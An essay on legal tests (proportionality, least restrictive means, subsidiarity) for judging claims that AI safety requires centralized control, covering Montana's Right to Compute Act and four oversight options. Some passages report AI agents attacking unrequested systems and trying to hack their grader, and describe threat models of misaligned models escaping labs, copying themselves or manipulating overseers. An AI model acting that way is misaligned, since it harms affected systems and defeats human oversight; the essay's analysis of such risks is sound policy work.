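# Judging claims that AI safety requires centralization: proportionality, least restrictive means and subsidiarity

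## The three legal tests and where they apply

Courts use proportionality, least restrictive means and subsidiarity to test a government's argument that no milder measure would work, or that no authority closer to the problem could deal with it. Proportionality began in German administrative law and spread through most of Europe. Least restrictive means is the strict American form of one step in the proportionality test. Subsidiarity is a principle of European Union law about which level of authority should act. All three are well suited to judging the claim, now common in AI policy, that only central control over chips, training, internal use, release or deployment can prevent a catastrophe.

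Suppose a country requires a license to train an AI model above a certain amount of computing power, and the licensing agency plans to issue very few. It turns down a company that has trained large models for years, and the company sues. The government argues that a capable enough model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because its developer can use it internally before releasing it and a thief can copy it. It concludes that only controlling training can prevent a catastrophe. The judges ask why controlling deployment would not be enough. The agency could let the company train any model it likes, test the finished model, and keep it off the market until it passes. Whether the government has a good answer depends on facts about AI, but the legal test that applies determines whether it needs one, and that test varies a great deal between legal systems.

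The two sides in this case disagree about where in a model's life the control should sit. There are six such points, or oversight stages:

- Chips and computing power: who may buy, own or rent the hardware that large models need.
- Training: who may produce a model above a given size or capability, and with what precautions.
- Internal use: what a developer may do with a finished model before outsiders have access, including using it to build the next one.
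- Release of weights: whether a developer may publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify them (open weights).
- Deployment to customers: on what terms a developer may offer access to a model while keeping the weights to itself.
- End use: what people may do with the model, for instance under the ordinary law of fraud.

A control at an early stage affects more people, including many who would never have done harm, so a court might ask whether a later one would be enough.

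### Proportionality in Europe

The test began in the late nineteenth century, when Prussia's administrative courts started striking down police orders that went further than the danger required. After 1949, West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court extended the idea to statutes. Its 1958 pharmacy judgment concerned a law similar to the one in the example. Bavaria let a new pharmacy open only where there was enough trade to support it, on the theory that pharmacists competing for too few customers would sell drugs carelessly. The Court accepted the public-health aim but struck down the law. It held that a legislature must try regulating how people practice a trade before it limits how many may enter, and that Bavaria could deal with careless selling directly.

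The modern proportionality test has four steps. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied them in a 2021 order upholding pandemic limits on social contact.

1. Legitimate aim. The measure must serve a purpose that the constitution permits. Protecting life and keeping hospitals working qualified easily. The judges also checked that the legislature had tenable grounds for thinking the danger real, among them the 5,049 Covid patients in intensive care on April 22, 2021.
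2. Suitability. The measure must contribute to its aim. A possibility that it will is enough, and the legislature need not have conclusive evidence that the measure works.
3. Necessity. The measure fails if some alternative would achieve the aim equally well, intrude less on the people whose rights are at stake, and put no heavier burden on third parties or the public.
4. Balancing. The benefit of the measure must be worth its burden.

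The necessity step is easier for governments to pass than its name suggests. Under the German court's standard, an alternative must clearly be as effective "in every respect", so one that is nearly as good does not count. Controlling deployment does nothing about a model stolen from the developer before any sale. For that reason alone, it might not count as equal to controlling training. The company's case would then rest on balancing, where the court asks whether the extra safety justifies shutting out most developers. The court also gives the legislature some room, called a margin of appreciation, to assess for itself facts that science has not settled.

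In Germany, interference with a basic right triggers this review. A company that cannot get a training license could invoke freedom of occupation, as the would-be pharmacist did, or the right to property. A research group could invoke freedom of science.

The European Union's proportionality test applies to every measure the Union takes, whether or not anyone's rights are at stake. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, reproduced in Lewik's *The use of Union competences article 5 TEU*, limits the content and form of Union action to what the aims of the Treaties require. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, follows steps much like the German ones, but it reviews the legislature's complicated political, economic or social choices only for manifest error. In the *Fedesa* case of 1990, farmers and drug makers challenged a ban on certain hormones in livestock. The Court upheld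 the ban, holding that only a manifestly inappropriate measure would be unlawful. It would probably review a Union license for training AI models just as leniently.

The Court reviews a Union measure more strictly when the measure seriously limits a right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has its own proportionality clause. In 2014 the Court annulled a directive that made telecom companies store everyone's call and location records, because it limited privacy more than was strictly necessary. The Charter also protects an AI company's freedom to conduct a business, but the Court has given legislatures wide scope to limit that freedom. A researcher who wanted to publish model weights and relied on freedom of expression would probably get stricter review.

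The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states in the European Convention on Human Rights, is less predictable. Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, found two versions of the necessity step in its judgments. The substantive version requires authorities to choose the less restrictive measure, while the procedural version only requires them to have considered it. When Hungarian police banned a trade-union protest of 50 to 100 people on the road to Budapest airport, the Court found a violation mainly because the police had not looked for a way to let the protest go ahead. Three judges, dissenting in part, pointed out that the police had offered another site. In a Turkish case about burials, Judge Lemmens objected to the substantive version altogether, because national authorities have no margin of appreciation left if only the least restrictive option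 is lawful.

In the licensing case, the government might win under the procedural version by producing a record showing that it had seriously considered controlling deployment and had reasons for rejecting it. Under the substantive version, the judges would have to decide for themselves whether controlling deployment would work.

### Strict scrutiny, rational basis and code as speech

American constitutional law has no general proportionality test. Judges first decide what kind of right a law affects, and that decision usually determines how strictly they review the law.

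Strict scrutiny is the most demanding standard of review. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, it applies to laws that restrict speech because of its content and to some other burdens on constitutional rights. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that it is using the least restrictive means of serving that interest. The encyclopedia's main example is *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Congress had required cable operators either to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or to show them only late at night. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because another provision already required operators to block a channel for any household that asked. The Court preferred this control at the receiving end to one at the source. The company in the licensing example would like a court to reason about training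 and deployment in the same way.

US courts would probably not apply the least restrictive means test to a law requiring a license to train AI. Most economic regulation in the United States faces only rational-basis review, under which a law stands if any conceivable legitimate reason supports it. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute*, an opinion piece critical of this standard, points out that the judge may supply the reason even if the legislature never thought of it. The piece predicts that courts in 49 states would apply rational-basis review to state laws on how companies develop and use AI. A government defending a training license would then win without having to explain why controlling deployment would not be enough.

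The prediction seems right for rules about chips and data centers, and it is probably right for training licenses too. Even religious practice gets little protection from a law that applies to everyone alike, a rule the MTSU encyclopedia traces to a 1990 decision, *Employment Division v. Smith*. The prediction is less certain for rules about publishing a model or about what a model may output, because the First Amendment's protection of speech may apply.

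Courts have only partly settled how far the First Amendment protects software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The order concerned what the program did when run, regardless of any ideas it might express. In such cases courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government needs an important interest and must not burden much more speech than that interest requires, but it does not have to choose the least restrictive means.

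Model weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is. They are billions of numbers that a training process sets, and nobody writes them or can read them the way a programmer reads a program. Still, a laboratory that publishes its weights tells other researchers something, and they analyze the model and build on it. No appellate court appears to have decided whether releasing weights is speech. If it is, the reasoning in *Corley* points to intermediate scrutiny for a limit that targets what the model can do. Whether a model's outputs are speech is also unsettled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a suit over a teenager's death was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech.

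An American government would therefore have to give the most justification for restricting the release of model weights and for regulating content, and the least for regulating chips. Advocates of centralization tend to focus on chips and training, where constitutional review is weakest.

### Subsidiarity

Proportionality in its German form and strict scrutiny protect people and companies that hold rights, while subsidiarity protects lower levels of authority. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, in *Title I Common Provisions*, applies wherever the Union does not have exclusive power. It allows the Union to act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, at national, regional or local level, and the Union can achieve it better because of the scale or effects of the action. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the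 purpose as safeguarding the member states' ability to take their own decisions, and a protocol to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* refers to taking decisions as closely as possible to the citizens.

Subsidiarity applies whenever legislation is proposed in a field where the Union shares power with its member states. This includes the AI Act, which rests mainly on the shared power to regulate the internal market. The Union must first have power over the matter, however. Under Article 5 it has only the powers that the member states have conferred on it, and the treaty leaves national security to them.

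Companies have raised subsidiarity in court. Vodafone and other mobile operators used it to challenge the EU's cap on roaming charges, and lost in 2010. But winning on this ground would be of limited value to a company, because each national government could still impose the same cap or license.

The United States has no equivalent rule. Congress may regulate interstate commerce even where the states could regulate it well enough themselves. The limits on Congress concern which powers it has and whether it may order state officials to carry out its programs.

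### Where dispersed power comes in

People who oppose centralized AI development often worry that one project, or very few, would hold too much power. None of these tests addresses that worry directly. No step in proportionality or strict scrutiny requires a judge to count how many independent developers would remain. Subsidiarity comes closer, but it keeps only governmental power dispersed, so twenty-seven national regulators could all license the same company.

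This interest usually comes before a court when someone sues over their own rights. A company without a license or a researcher forbidden to publish can bring a claim, and if they win, more developers stay in the field as a by-product. This works only where there is a restriction to challenge. A government could concentrate a great deal of capability in one enormous publicly funded AI project without giving anyone a claim under either test, as long as it did not restrict anyone else. A company that gets a license has no reason to sue, and citizens who might later suffer from its power would find it hard to show a present injury.

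Federal structure can also guard against concentrated power. Where states or member states keep their own regulators, those regulators can publicly disagree with the central authority, and a court that enforces the division of powers protects this arrangement whatever its reasons. A policy analyst has more freedom than a judge and can count concentrated power as a harm in the balancing step. That seems legitimate as long as the analyst discloses this addition, since no court has fixed how much weight concentrated power should get.

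### Montana's Right to Compute Act

One American state has written a strict test for limits on computing into its statutes, partly with the idea of keeping computing dispersed. In *Right to compute explained*, Barkley and Chinault warn that such limits could force people and businesses to rely on centralized cloud providers, and they regard licensing above a computing threshold as in itself an infringement of the right to compute. Both work at the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for such laws.

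The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contains a finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Under its operative sentence, now in the state code as the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

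The definitions do much of the work. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning, so the Act reaches every oversight stage from chips to end use. Government actions include ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices as well as laws. An interest counts as compelling only if it concerns the protection of the public, carries the greatest weight, and "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means", which puts the American necessity step inside the definition of the interest. The Act gives four examples of such interests:

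- making sure that critical infrastructure under the control of an AI system has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing or ending common-law nuisances from the physical plant of data centers.

The Act also imposes one duty on users of AI. Anyone who runs critical infrastructure wholly or partly with a "critical" AI system must adopt a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan that meets federal requirements also suffices. The operator does not have to develop the policy until the system is in service. An earlier title of the bill called for shutdown capabilities, but the legislature replaced them with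 the policy. A system is critical if its role is to make a "consequential decision" or contribute substantially to one, but the Act does not define that term. The definition of a critical system excludes narrow procedural tools, a long list of ordinary software such as spam filters and spreadsheets, and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content. The Act leaves intellectual property law unchanged, disclaims any effect on federal law, and took effect on its approval in April 2025.

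If a Montana agency issued the training license in the example, it would have to show that controlling deployment would not be enough. Preventing a catastrophe is not one of the four listed interests, but the list is not exhaustive, and the preamble acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing may pose a high risk to public safety. The hard part for the agency would be proving that no milder measure would work.

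The Act's reach over AI safety is nonetheless small. It binds the state and its counties, cities and towns, so it would not affect a federal license. It may not bind the Montana legislature either, since a legislature can ordinarily override an old statute with a new one. Appleseed AI expects lawmakers to have to justify future AI laws with evidence, but they will have to only if the state's courts agree that the constitution itself contains a right to compute. The Act's wording is also ambiguous. Its operative sentence refers to restrictions on lawful computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights", which could mean that every such restriction infringes them or that a challenger must first prove that a particular one does.

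Other states have considered similar laws. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* that is essentially identical to Montana's, according to the R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*. But Barkley and Chinault's spring 2026 list still showed Montana as the only state to have enacted one.

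New Hampshire came close to enacting a right to compute. Its bill, as reproduced in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026), based the right on privacy as well as property and expression. Testimony from the trade association NetChoice, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), supported the bill as a strict scrutiny standard. The New Hampshire General Court's docket, *relative to the right to compute* (2026), records a 15–0 committee vote and passage by the House in March 2026. The Senate sent the bill to interim study on May 14, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as not having become law. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* was still in a House committee in March 2026, and a South Carolina bill was at the introduction stage. Gizmodo's *Right-to-compute laws are spreading across the US as electricity bills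 skyrocket* adds South Dakota to the states that considered the idea and reports that an Idaho bill did not get past committee.

No court appears to have applied the Montana test yet, but it has already affected what local officials will attempt. When a developer proposed a 5,000-acre data center near Broadview, residents asked Yellowstone County to block it, but the commissioners were unsure whether they could regulate it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," the commission's chair said (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). Opponents then sought a ballot measure requiring two-thirds of voters to approve any data center, but a judge ruled that the deadline for signatures had passed (KXLF, *Judge rules deadline has passed for signatures for Yellowstone County data center*).

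The first real test may come from Missoula. In October 2026, the city council broadened its definition of a data center to close what city staff called a loophole (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). The old rule allowed a data center if it filled less than half of a building, and the local company CubCloud AI used about 20 percent of its building, according to *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (MATR, 2026). The new definition is based on equipment, regardless of floor area. CubCloud sued on November 4 with lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group in Arizona. One of them argued that a blanket rule that covers a company like CubCloud cannot be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution (quoted in Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The city attorney has said that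 Missoula will defend the ordinance.

Missoula can probably name a compelling interest, since the Act lists data-center nuisances as one. Tailoring looks harder for the city to show. A limit on noise or light would address those nuisances directly and let a small, quiet operator stay in business, so the judge may well ask Missoula why such a limit would not be enough.

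## Turning "safety requires centralization" into a claim that can be tested

Missoula can at least point to the harms it wants to prevent, but people who call for central control of AI are often much vaguer. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and warns that jobs, freedom and perhaps lives are at stake. Nationalization might protect one of these and do nothing for the others. Opponents can be just as vague. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute, 2026) says the other side wants powerful technology "centrally managed, or potentially even owned by the government", though a government can manage a technology centrally without owning it.

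A judge cannot ask whether a milder measure would work until someone says what it has to achieve. A claim that a court or analyst can test has five parts:

- Harm: what the measure is supposed to prevent.
- Level of protection: how unlikely the government wants that harm to be.
- Stage: where in a model's life the control applies.
- Function: what exactly is central, whether rule-making, inspection, a veto, the development of models or their use.
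- Comparison: which milder alternatives would supposedly fall short.

### From slogan to testable sentence

Suppose someone says "AI is too dangerous to leave to the labs" and, when asked which danger they mean, describes a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. They fear that such a model will cause a catastrophe while a lab is still using it internally. Terrorism and unemployment are then irrelevant to their argument, however serious they are.

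There is some evidence for this harm. According to Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a swarm of AI agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, based on misbehavior that has already happened.

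"Catastrophe" also needs a threshold. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, covered mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). The example here uses at least a thousand deaths or $100 billion in damage. Such a threshold only marks where a special power begins, and ordinary law still deals with smaller harms. Ackerman misses this in writing that, because Anthropic wants regulators to block a release that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, the company would permit a model to kill or seriously injure up to 50.

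The next step is to set the level of protection. Suppose the government wants to keep the chance of such a catastrophe below one in a thousand per year, a figure chosen for illustration. The example applies this limit to all labs combined, because the public presumably cares about the total risk. If the limit applied to each lab separately, ten labs could each run an independent risk of almost one in a thousand, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be close to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about one in a hundred. Limiting the total favors having fewer labs, unless the remaining labs run higher risks.

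The harm occurs during internal use, but the control can apply at another stage, and this supporter wants it at training. Amodei's earlier proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, put it at deployment. According to the blogger saanyaojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, outside testers would examine the most powerful models before deployment, and the government could block any that failed. A lab might have been using a model internally for some time before it was tested.

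The supporter must also say which functions should be central, because real proposals often divide them. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a favorable opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says that under the Obernolte–Trahan bill in Congress, the government would set the standard and licensed private verifiers would inspect products. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Only the rule-making would be fully central. The supporter wants more centralization than that, namely a national authority with a veto over training.

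Slogans most often leave out the comparison. Here the obvious alternatives are published safety plans and outside evaluators working inside the labs. With all five parts in place, the slogan becomes:

> A national authority must be able to block training runs at every large developer if the yearly chance that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe while in use inside one of the country's labs is to stay below one in a thousand. Neither published safety plans nor outside evaluators inside the labs would keep the chance that low.

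This claim is false if evaluators alone would keep the risk under the limit. It is also false if the veto would not do so, since a measure that misses its target can hardly be necessary for reaching it. Someone who thinks only that a veto would help, or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, is making a weaker claim, for which "requires" is too strong.

### Central oversight and central development

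Suppose the sentence said that a national body must train all the most capable models itself. That would be centralized development instead of centralized oversight, and it would need different evidence. Proof that labs hide incidents is a good reason to inspect them, but it doesn't show that they should merge. When people use "centralization" for both, an advocate can show that inspections are needed and then claim to have justified a national project, while a critic can argue against inspections by describing the dangers of a monopoly.

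*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, avoids this by defining centralization narrowly. It is about projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at all cognitive tasks. Centralization here means that only one project does pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Rules that enforce good safety practice do not count, and neither does a regulator that decides which new training runs may go ahead. The note lists approval by a "centralized body" among the ways to govern several competing projects. On this definition, development is still decentralized if one regulator has a veto over ten developers, even though oversight is centralized.

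They draw the line there because a single project would concentrate power, which they tentatively consider the main objection to it. A regulator that can refuse permission has considerable power, but it does not have sole control of the technology. The same distinction applies between countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research. The agreement would centralize limits and verification without requiring a central developer.

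Oversight can turn into centralized development. If a licensing authority approves only one applicant, it has created a single project, even if the statute provides only for oversight. A government might also centralize development without a licensing law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce supplies to national defense, might allow the government to monopolize the necessary computing power, though whether the Act extends that far is contested. It is therefore safer to judge centralization by the number of developers who can still train models than by the wording of the law.

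### One project that only pre-trains

Davidson has also proposed an arrangement between the two. A single "Pre-Training Project" would do all the pre-training and assess the models for catastrophic risks. It could do whatever further training that work requires, including making AI agents for research, but nothing else. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build software that lets them use tools, sell access, and check safety for particular uses.

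The project is attractive because it could not set monopoly prices for the public or use its profits and its AI to lobby. Western developers also would not race each other at pre-training, because only the project could increase the computing power used for this stage, adjusted for better algorithms. A race with other countries would still be possible. Davidson concedes that more work is needed to find out whether anyone could keep the project's power within these limits.

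Of the five functions, pre-training is centralized and commercial use is dispersed. Inspection is less satisfactory because the project assesses its own models for the gravest risks unless someone else monitors it closely. The exception for research agents also leaves highly capable AI working inside the project, where the harm described in the testable sentence would occur.

The boundary around pre-training may not hold either. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when lawmakers first proposed thresholds based on computing power, the standard view was that pre-training took up about 99 percent of a model's training budget. By mid-2025, industry observers put later training at 10 to 20 percent of the budget and expected that share to grow. Some models also do much better without further training when they get more computing time to work on a question. The more capability companies can add after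 pre-training, the more they can still race each other there.

### Two ways to rig the test

Whoever words the aim can often decide the result. A government defending a training license might say it wants "to ensure that no company trains a powerful model without official approval". Only a license does that, so every alternative fails by definition. The aim "to prevent dangerous models from existing" has a similar problem that is harder to spot. It excludes controls on internal use, release and deployment before anyone has compared them, because they all apply to a model that already exists. Stating the aim as preventing a harm to people, without specifying the measure or the stage at which it applies, avoids this problem.

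The opposite trick is to state an aim so vague that nearly any measure serves it, such as "making AI safe". The suitability step then screens out almost nothing. At the necessity step, each side can choose its own meaning of "safe". The government can argue that no alternative makes AI quite as safe, and the company can argue that a published plan makes it safe enough. "Pacing" AI development has the same weakness. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes it one of five principles for legislation, but the think tank IFP finds the term vague and open to many policies. A bill with pacing as its aim would have to state what the extra time is for.

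The outcome of the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. c. Moriarity* (2015) depended on how a law's purpose was described. Four members of the armed forces, convicted by military judges, argued that the law gave military courts too much reach. They said its purpose was to deal with offences directly connected to discipline, efficiency and morale, and pointed out that it also covered crimes with no such connection. The Court held that this description was too narrow and upheld the law under a broader one. It said a proper description lies somewhere between a general social value and a near-repetition of the provision itself. The case concerned overbreadth, where a broad purpose helps the government because more of the law's effects fit it. In a dispute about necessity, the government usually prefers a narrow purpose because it rules out more of the alternatives.

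### Zero risk as a level of protection

Trade law deals with levels of protection more explicitly than most constitutional courts do. Members of the World Trade Organization may restrict imports to keep out disease, but no more than their chosen level of protection requires. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule to Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon. A panel had inferred Australia's level of protection from the measure it thought Australia was using. The Appellate Body rejected this method because the level is an objective and the measure is an instrument for reaching it. Inferring the level from the measure assumes that the measure always achieves its objective.

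The distinction mattered because Australia had said it wanted "very low" risk, not zero, while a complete ban reflects zero risk. An alternative therefore only had to reach the level Australia had announced. This test is easier for alternatives to pass than the German one, which compares them with the challenged measure in every respect. If a government says it will accept a one-in-a-thousand risk, then by the Appellate Body's reasoning it cannot reject outside evaluators who meet that level merely because a national project would be safer.

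The Appellate Body added that a government need not express its level of protection as a number, but must state it clearly enough for the test to be applied. If it doesn't, a panel may infer the level from the measure itself. This rule is meant to stop governments from escaping review, but it might favor a vague government over a candid one when the measure is a total ban, because the inferred level is then zero risk, which hardly any alternative can meet.

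The Appellate Body also accepted that a country may openly choose zero risk. That standard would do little to help choose between AI measures, because almost every measure under discussion would fail it. A licensing authority would still approve some training runs, and a national project would still use its models internally, so both leave some risk. Amodei writes that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" and opposes a general pause. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development can proceed "without these risks". Taken literally, that condition might never be met, though they may well mean that the risks should be very small.

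A court can also check whether a government demands zero risk consistently. Australia let in other fish products that posed similar dangers, and Atik (2004), in *The Weakest Link*, attributes Australia's defeat to this inconsistency. A government would have the same problem if it demanded zero risk from private labs while its own defense laboratories used equally capable models.

### Options A to D

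Suppose a government adopts the aim in the testable sentence, which is to keep the yearly chance that a misaligned model used inside a lab causes a catastrophe to less than one in a thousand. It is considering four options. Option B includes everything in A, and C includes everything in B.

Option A is transparency. Every large developer must publish a safety plan and report incidents, and both duties cover internal use as well as products on sale. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that without a disclosure requirement, the government cannot be confident that it knows what capabilities companies are creating. Under this option, each lab writes its own plan, and nobody outside the lab can stop it from training or using a model.

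Option B puts outside evaluators in each lab. Amodei proposes giving them ongoing access like an employee's, so they can verify that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators in option B can look at everything relevant and report their findings to the government, but they have no veto.

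Option C adds the veto, so a national authority must approve any training run that a large developer expects to produce a significantly more capable model, and it can refuse or set conditions. Many developers stay in business. Defining a training run is difficult, because a lab may restart a failed run, generate its own training data with another model, or let a model keep learning after deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing, instead of to models above a certain size. Option C takes the same approach and counts substantial further training of an existing model as a "run".

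Option D is a single national project, under direct government control, that alone may train the country's most capable models. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether this is wise but describes how to make it safer. A board with legal authority from Congress would approve new training runs and any expansion of what the AI systems may do. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and technical staff would have a protected channel for dissent. These precautions are needed because a model inside a national project could still copy itself outside the project or manipulate the people overseeing it.

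| Option | Safety rules | Inspection | Who can stop a training run | Who trains and uses the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each lab, within a legal duty to publish | Each lab | The lab | Many developers |
| B | As in A | Outside evaluators | The lab | Many developers |
| C | A national authority | Outside evaluators, reporting to the authority | The lab or the authority | Many developers |
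| D | The government | The project's own auditors | The project's board | One project |

Parts of A and B already exist on a voluntary basis. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. The baseline for comparison should therefore be these commitments plus existing law, including liability for negligence. Amodei wants any new legislation to preserve that liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

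It is unfair to compare an ideal version of one option with a poor version of another. Forethought considers the difference between one project and several much less significant than the difference between good and bad versions of either. A test should compare a national project that has an independent board with a well-staffed licensing authority, not with today's voluntary promises.

### The burdens to count

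The necessity and balancing steps both require a list of what each option costs, and to whom:

- Developers' costs. Compliance takes staff and time, and inspectors see trade secrets. As saanyaojha points out, big labs can hire lawyers and former regulators, while smaller ones struggle with the bill.
- Limits on rights. These include property, occupation, speech and scientific freedom. For the United States, *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely lawsuits under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment.
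- Lost benefits. The public may get useful AI later, or pay more for it. A single project would lack a competitor's incentive to sell better products sooner and more cheaply.
- Lost safety work. Rival labs examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible.
- Other risks. One project might attract more serious attempts to steal its models, for example.
- Lost local powers. States or member countries may no longer be able to set their own rules.
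- Lost checks on whoever holds control.

Theft is on the list of burdens because it falls outside the aim, which concerns misaligned models in use inside a lab. If an option makes the harm from those models more likely, perhaps by pushing another country to race, the increase should be included in the estimate of how much protection the option gives. Counting it as a burden too would count it twice.

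An analyst who doesn't count the loss of checks on power will underestimate the downsides of the most centralized options. Forethought explains that with a single project, fewer outsiders have both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, including any secret loyalty built into an AI system. The government and the project also become less independent of each other. A board and auditors can replace some of these checks, but because they exist as a matter of policy, a later government can remove them more easily than it can remove a competitor.

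The other options differ on this point. Option A removes almost no checks, and B adds one if the evaluators are independent. Option C leaves rival labs in place, but an authority that can refuse a training run can also favor its friends or extract concessions from a company it dislikes, and whoever wins the next election inherits that power. Hashim, discussing the White House's 2026 decisions on AI deployment in *Government control of AI has begun*, argued that Trump's supporters may welcome such discretion now but will not if Democrats win in 2028.

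## Suitability: whether control at a given stage reaches the risk

The government in the example now has an aim and four options. Before judges compare the options, they check whether each would help reduce the harm. Governments usually pass this suitability step easily, since even a measure that helps only a little can qualify.

EU law also requires a government to pursue its aim consistently. In *Hartlauer* (2009), a company wanted to open dental clinics in Austria, and the authorities refused because existing dentists could meet the demand. Austria said it was protecting the planning and finances of its health service. But group practices, which could offer the same treatment, needed no permission. The Court of Justice held that, because of this exemption, the rule did not pursue its aim in a consistent and systematic way. A company that needs a license to train a model could make the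 same complaint if a rival with an equally capable model needed none.

American judges have no separate suitability step, but a law under strict scrutiny can fail if it leaves much of the problem unregulated. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted violent books and films. A ban on publishing model weights might face the same objection if Americans could still download equally capable models from abroad.

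### From model to harm

An analyst can check suitability by writing out the path from the model to the harm, marking where the control would interrupt it, and then looking for routes around that point. For the misaligned model in the testable sentence, the path looks roughly like this:

1. A company obtains enough computing power to train a highly capable model.
2. It trains the model, which turns out to pursue aims that nobody intended.
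3. Its staff put many copies to work inside the company, for instance on AI research.
4. Some copies get into systems that have nothing to do with their task.
5. They do enormous damage before anyone can stop them.

A limit on chips interrupts this path at the start, and a veto over training interrupts it before the model exists. Outside evaluators can notice that staff are giving the model too much access, but under option B they can only report it. A rule about selling the model to customers does not interrupt the path anywhere.

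The verdict on that last rule would be different if the harm were a terrorist attack. The attacker would get access to a model, work around its safeguards and use its advice to build a weapon. A company that screens its customers and filters the model's answers interrupts that path directly. Whether a control is suitable therefore depends on which harm it is meant to prevent.

Developers who get around a control often do so by moving the activity to another stage, company or country, or by using a technique that the rule doesn't count. A control can be suitable even if such a route exists. Its suitability depends much more on how many developers would take the route, how soon they could, and whether they would be the dangerous ones.

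### Chips and training thresholds

Most existing rules for the largest models start from the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise, and the developer takes on extra duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later training of the same model toward the total.

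California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses more models than its drafters probably expected. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that, according to Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress. As backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from rewards, so omitting that training does not explain the low totals.

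Anthropic may still be subject to the law. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety plan once it has trained a single model above the line, and a reply to backslashN suggests that Anthropic's strongest models may well have exceeded it. But duties tied to a particular model, such as reporting incidents, do not cover the smaller models. It is also unclear from Kaplan's statement how many of those smaller models would fall below the EU's line as well.

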